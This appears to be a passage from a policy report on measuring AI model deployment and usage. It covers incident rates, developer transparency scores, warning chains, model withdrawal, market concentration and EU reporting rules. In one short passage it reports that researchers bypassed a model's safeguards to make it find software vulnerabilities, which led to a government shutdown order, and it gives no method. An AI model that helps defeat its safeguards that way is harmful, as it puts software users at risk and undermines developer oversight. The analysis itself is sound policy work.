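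Calibration to a survey looks more promising, at least for consumer chat. A statistical office could ask a random sample of people which chatbots they use, and ask permission to check whether a telemetry firm's data include them. Suppose 200 respondents use a Chinese chatbot and the telemetry detects 80 of them, while it detects 400 of the 600 who use an American one. The coverages are 40 and 67 percent, and their ratio is 0.6. Analysts need this ratio for the coverage formula, and now have to guess it. With only 200 users of Chinese chatbots, chance could put the ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7, but that would still be far better than a guess.

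A random sample works badly for measuring token use, because a few customers account for so much of it. Business statisticians handle this problem by surveying every very large firm and only a sample of the rest. The number of very large AI customers is manageable. More than 200 companies each use over a trillion tokens a year through ByteDance's cloud, according to 证券时报. A statistical office could ask the large customers in its own country for their bills instead of asking managers what they remember. An API bill usually lists the tokens used by each model, so it would also show which models customers are using, which most surveys can't.

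## What oversight and risk assessment need from deployment data

The harm to expect from AI depends on how much people use each model, how often it fails and how much damage each failure does. Risk assessors can write this as

expected harm = Σ (uses × probability of failure per use × harm per failure)

where the sum covers every model in every setting in which people use it. Deployment data supply the number of uses. If an assessor finds only half of them, the estimate of harm will be half what it should be, however carefully someone has tested the model.

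The formula also shows why use in a hospital or a power grid can account for a much larger share of expected harm than of tokens. For example, a general chatbot might answer 1 billion questions a month. If one answer in a million does harm, at an average cost of $100, the expected harm is $100,000 a month. A hospital tool that calculates drug doses might answer only 1 million questions a month, but if one answer in 100,000 does harm, at an average cost of $100,000, the expected harm is $1 million a month. If all the requests are equally long, the hospital tool has 0.1 percent of the tokens and 91 percent of the expected harm. No public token count separates hospitals from other users, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

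User counts can also miss the people at risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. It excludes people who only encounter the model's output, because otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user. It also puts critical settings such as health care outside its scope. The definition is reasonable for a legal threshold, but an estimate of exposure has to include people who bear the risk without using the model. If a nurse uses an AI dosing tool for 500 patients, for example, the study's definition counts the nurse and none of the patients.

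### Incident counts need a count of use

Suppose model A has 100 million users and 50 reported incidents in a year, while model B has 5 million users and 10 incidents. A has five times as many incidents, but B looks four times as dangerous because its rate is 2 per million users and A's is 0.5.

Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for B's rate, based on 10 incidents, is about 1.0 to 3.7 per million, and A's is about 0.4 to 0.7. An error in the number of users could easily explain the difference. If B has more than 20 million users, over four times the number counted, its rate is below A's.

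An error of that size is quite possible for an open-weight model. B's developer might count the 5 million people who use its own app and miss another 16 million who use the model through other companies' products. B's true rate would then be 0.48 per million.

Incident counts can be just as misleading. If journalists and users report one in ten of A's incidents but half of B's, the true numbers are 500 and 20, or 5 and 4 per million. Incidents in countries with few technology reporters, or in languages that a database's editors don't read, are probably the least likely to appear.

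Public AI incident databases don't include the number of uses because they rely mostly on news stories and submissions, and people don't report uses that go well. Aviation regulators can calculate accidents per million flights because airlines record every flight. For AI, the companies that run the models hold the equivalent records.

Even a company's user total may not cover the same model versions as the reported incidents. News stories that attribute harm to ChatGPT rarely identify the model version, and ChatGPT's billion users are spread over several versions. A useful incident rate needs data on incidents and usage for the same version, period, country and setting. Where possible, it should count uses rather than users, because a person who asks 100 questions a day has more chances to receive a harmful answer than someone who asks one.

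### What developers disclose about use

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because 55 of the questions were new and the set of companies was different, but some companies did stop publishing information they had published before.

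Five of the questions are about usage data, including one on the amount of use and one on where it occurs. Companies averaged only 25 percent on these five.

| Score on the five usage questions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Writer |
| 80% | IBM |
| 60% | Anthropic |
| 20% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Midjourney, OpenAI |
| 0% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI |

These scores imply that between one and seven companies received credit for geography. Alibaba and DeepSeek received no credit for any usage question, and their use outside China is one of the things the data covers least.

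A company can score high without publishing useful numbers. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. They give credit to a company that admits it lacks information and names who holds it, which is presumably how Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned full marks. OpenAI has since begun to publish its Signals data, so it would probably score higher now, though Signals gives countries' ranks instead of amounts.

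### Whom to warn about a flaw

When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model, the people who need to know are often several companies away from its developer. The clinic in Nairobi described earlier uses an assistant from a Berlin company, which reaches Alibaba's Qwen through OpenRouter and a host in Virginia. If Alibaba discovered the flaw, its warning would have to go to the host, then to OpenRouter, then to the Berlin company, and then to the clinic. If 80 percent of warnings get through each of these four steps, only 41 percent will reach the clinic (0.8⁴).

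National usage figures can show which countries' authorities to alert first and whether a public announcement is worth the alarm it causes. They don't include users' contact details, so to warn particular users, an authority needs companies to keep records of their own customers and pass warnings along, but it doesn't need a central list of everyone who uses AI.

Self-hosted models are much harder to trace. Hugging Face's download logs give developers only a scrambled identifier for each downloader, so Alibaba couldn't use them to contact the people who downloaded Qwen. Many people have also modified the models they downloaded, and a notice on Qwen's page wouldn't appear on the pages of these derivatives. Tags that name the parent model would help Hugging Face find many of the derivatives' publishers, but identifying an untagged derivative would require one of the identity tests described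 earlier, and neither method would work for private derivatives.

### Whether anyone can withdraw a model

A developer can shut off a closed model quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

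The order took away Americans' access too because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Better data on where users are wouldn't have solved this, because an IP address can suggest that someone is in Boston but can't show whether they are American or French. An order based on location would have been easier to apply narrowly, though people could have evaded it with VPNs.

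The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. It had to restore access separately through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Atlantic Council argues in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) that the episode showed that the United States lacks a clear public process for restricting a model.

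Nobody has published how many people lost access. In its statement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for only three days, so this figure most likely counts people who could have used it, and probably far fewer had done so. The difference matters when a government weighs the harm of a shutdown against its benefit.

When the new safety filter on the restored Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A count of requests addressed to Fable 5 will therefore include some that Opus answered.

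No order could remove an open-weight model this way. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Companies that host models for others are an obvious candidate. If hosts in cooperating countries handle 70 percent of an open model's use, hosts elsewhere handle 10 percent and users' own machines handle 20 percent, an order to the cooperating hosts can stop at most 70 percent of that use. It will stop less if their customers switch to hosts elsewhere or run the model themselves.

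The legal obstacles may be as serious as the technical ones. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government little legal room to regulate open-weight models.

The Fable 5 case also shows why a regulator should know which other models are in use. The government acted on a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Moonshot's models are also much harder to withdraw because the company publishes their weights.

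### How many services would fail together

A country where every hospital uses the same model has a different problem from one where hospitals use ten models, even if each model fails equally often. Researchers can measure this difference with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which they also use to measure how concentrated downloads are.

If ten medical products are each used by 10 percent of hospitals, the HHI by product is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which suggests a diverse market. But if seven of the products run on the same model and the other three each run on their own, the shares by model are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and the HHI by model is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52.

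Suppose each model fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On average, 1 percent of hospitals are affected each day, whether they use ten separate models or 70 percent of them share one. But with ten separate models, half the hospitals would lose their tool at once about one day in 40 million, while with the shared model, 70 percent would lose it on three or four days a year.

The HHI is a natural measure here because it determines how much the share of affected hospitals varies from day to day. If every model fails with probability *p*,

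variance of the affected share = *p*(1 − *p*) × HHI

so the rise from 0.10 to 0.52 makes the variance 5.2 times as large without changing the average.

The calculation assumes that models fail independently, which is often wrong. Models trained on the same text, or on each other's output, may make the same mistakes. Ten different models hosted by one cloud company could all stop during one outage. An analyst should therefore calculate the index once by base model, to measure exposure to a flaw in shared weights, and once by host, to measure exposure to a power cut.

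Dependence on a model also matters less if a service can switch to another. When Fable 5 was shut down in June, its customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, and few products can have come to rely on it in three days. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would have been much harder on them, particularly on the 42 percent of organisations in Wiz's cloud inventory that depended on a single managed model.

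Nobody can calculate these indexes for a real country's hospitals or banks today, because the public data don't show which model most products use or which products the hospitals have bought.

### Laws that depend on the number of users

Some laws already depend on knowing how many people use a model or service. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by models' impact on the European market "due to their reach". Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk. One criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. Another is high impact on the market, which the Commission must presume once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

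"Made available" is an odd measure of a model's impact. Read literally, it would cover a model that a cloud company offered to 10,000 European business customers, even if only ten of them ever used it. A model inside a popular app might have only one registered business user, the app's maker, and still reach millions of people.

Röttger and colleagues argue that the law allows the Commission to consider reach even when a model isn't among the most capable. Their main worry is bias. If a chatbot slightly favours one side of a political question, the effect on one user is trivial, but the same slant repeated to 50 million people could shift public opinion. They accept that considering reach would bring more companies under the rules and could draw attention away from the most dangerous models. The draft code of practice they examined concentrated on risks from advanced capabilities and treated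 reach as secondary.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a simpler test. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that category. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users for ChatGPT over the six months to March, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 services under these rules.

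The Commission relied on user figures that the companies declared (PPC Land, 2026). ChatGPT was so far above the threshold that a moderate error wouldn't have mattered. But its declared 159 million users are hard to reconcile with Eurostat's 2025 survey, whose figure of 32.7 percent implies roughly 110 million users of all generative AI tools combined. ChatGPT grew between the two dates, and one person can have two accounts. If a service declared 44 million users, a regulator would want to know how much of such a gap each explanation accounts for.

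ChatGPT's designation should improve the public data, because Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to publish their average monthly users for each member state. The figures will show how many people use ChatGPT in Cyprus or Denmark, which Signals does not. They won't identify the model versions or cover products that reach OpenAI's models through its API. A model could run inside five apps with 20 million European users each without any of the apps reaching the threshold for designation. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions.

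The United States has asked for similar information. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, but didn't specify whether adoption means downloads, users, tokens or spending. The choice of measure can greatly affect the results, as in the centre's download chart, where OpenAI ranked first because of GPT-2.

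It is unclear whether American rules on new models take use into account. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the government hasn't published its framework for reviewing new models, and we don't yet know which models it covers.

### Monthly reports from developers and hosts

Röttger and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for filling these gaps. Every organisation that makes a general-purpose model available to many people in the EU would report its user numbers each month to the authority that enforces the AI Act. These organisations would include developers, outside hosts, app makers and companies that run a model for their own staff.

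For each model, the organisation would give the number of registered users of its apps, the number of internet addresses from which unregistered people used them, and the number of API users. Only those who sent more than a minimum number of requests would count, to exclude people who tried the model just once. The authority would then add up the reported numbers for each model. The researchers expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of organisations. Because nobody knows the actual number of organisations, they suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds.

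The proposal would capture the use of open-weight models at commercial hosts, which the models' developers can't see. It would also list exact versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because the law applies to models, not products. It covers only the EU as a whole, but adding a column for the user's country would take little work, since hosts already have billing and internet addresses. Both are imperfect guides to location, so the report should state which one the company used.

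Adding up the reports could count some people several times. If three apps each report 2 million users of the same model, the true number could be anywhere from 2 million to 6 million. With a legal threshold of 5 million, the amount of overlap would determine whether the model reached it. Röttger and colleagues consider the overall effect of double counting negligible but give no data to support this.

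Companies will object that usage figures are trade secrets. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that figures on computing power would help rivals work out its methods. That reason is much less convincing for user counts, which reveal little about how a company built a model, though they could show rivals which countries to target. A regulator could receive exact figures in confidence and publish ranges six months later, which would make them much less useful to rivals.

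Usage data from small markets needs extra protection. If one bank accounts for 90 percent of a model's use in Cyprus, publishing the national total nearly reveals the bank's own use. Statistical offices already withhold figures that one or two firms dominate, and the same rule would work here.

Cloud companies could provide an important part of these reports from their own logs, but those logs don't cover models that customers install on rented machines. A law that made the companies look for such models would require them to inspect their customers' private systems, which is a serious intrusion for the sake of a better statistic. The law could instead cover only services in which the cloud company runs the model, but this would leave the models on rented machines uncounted.

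State surveillance is a more serious objection. A government with customer-level records could use them to find journalists or opposition groups that rely on a foreign chatbot. Regular reports therefore shouldn't include names, account numbers or the text of requests, and a law should prevent the police from using the reports. Such a law would offer little protection in a country whose government ignores it. Hosts could instead publish the same table for every country, without giving any government the underlying records.

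### Registers and surveys

A register of high-stakes systems could show which hospitals depend on a model, which monthly user counts wouldn't. Each entry would need to give the organisation, product, model version, host and what the organisation would do if the model became unavailable. An authority could use the register to send warnings and to calculate how heavily hospitals or power companies rely on the same models. Unlike reports from developers, the register could include self-hosted models, because the organisation that uses the system would have to register it.

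The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a database of high-risk systems and requires most entries to list the member states where a system is available. The database has no separate field for the general-purpose model inside each system, so it might not help an official find every hospital system built on a particular version of Qwen.

Suppliers could register the technical details once to reduce the cost of registration, particularly for small clinics that may not know which model their software uses. A supplier serving 500 clinics would make one full entry, and each clinic would only have to confirm that it uses the product. The supplier would have to update the entry whenever it changed the model, or the register would soon be wrong.

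A public register could help attackers by revealing which model a power grid depends on. Officials could publish totals by sector and keep individual entries confidential. This is a reasonable compromise, although anyone who stole those entries would have a list of targets. The case for a register is therefore strongest where a model's failure could injure many people, and weak for ordinary office software.

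Surveys are the best remaining way to find self-hosted use in ordinary companies. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys for enforcing the AI Act, because most people don't know which version of a model they use and monthly surveys of every member state would be expensive. Both points are convincing for consumers but weaker for firms that installed a model themselves, since someone on the technical staff can look up its name. An annual survey would be too slow to show when a model crossed a legal threshold, but it could show whether self-hosting accounts for 5 or 50 percent of business use.

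All of these methods would still miss people who run models on their own laptops. Röttger and colleagues leave them out because they are unlikely to change a total in the millions. That is sensible for risks that grow with the number of ordinary users, but deliberate misuse is different because one attacker with a downloaded model could do enormous harm without visibly changing any count of users. To assess that risk, an assessor needs to know what the model can do and whether copies are still available, and the number of users is of little help.
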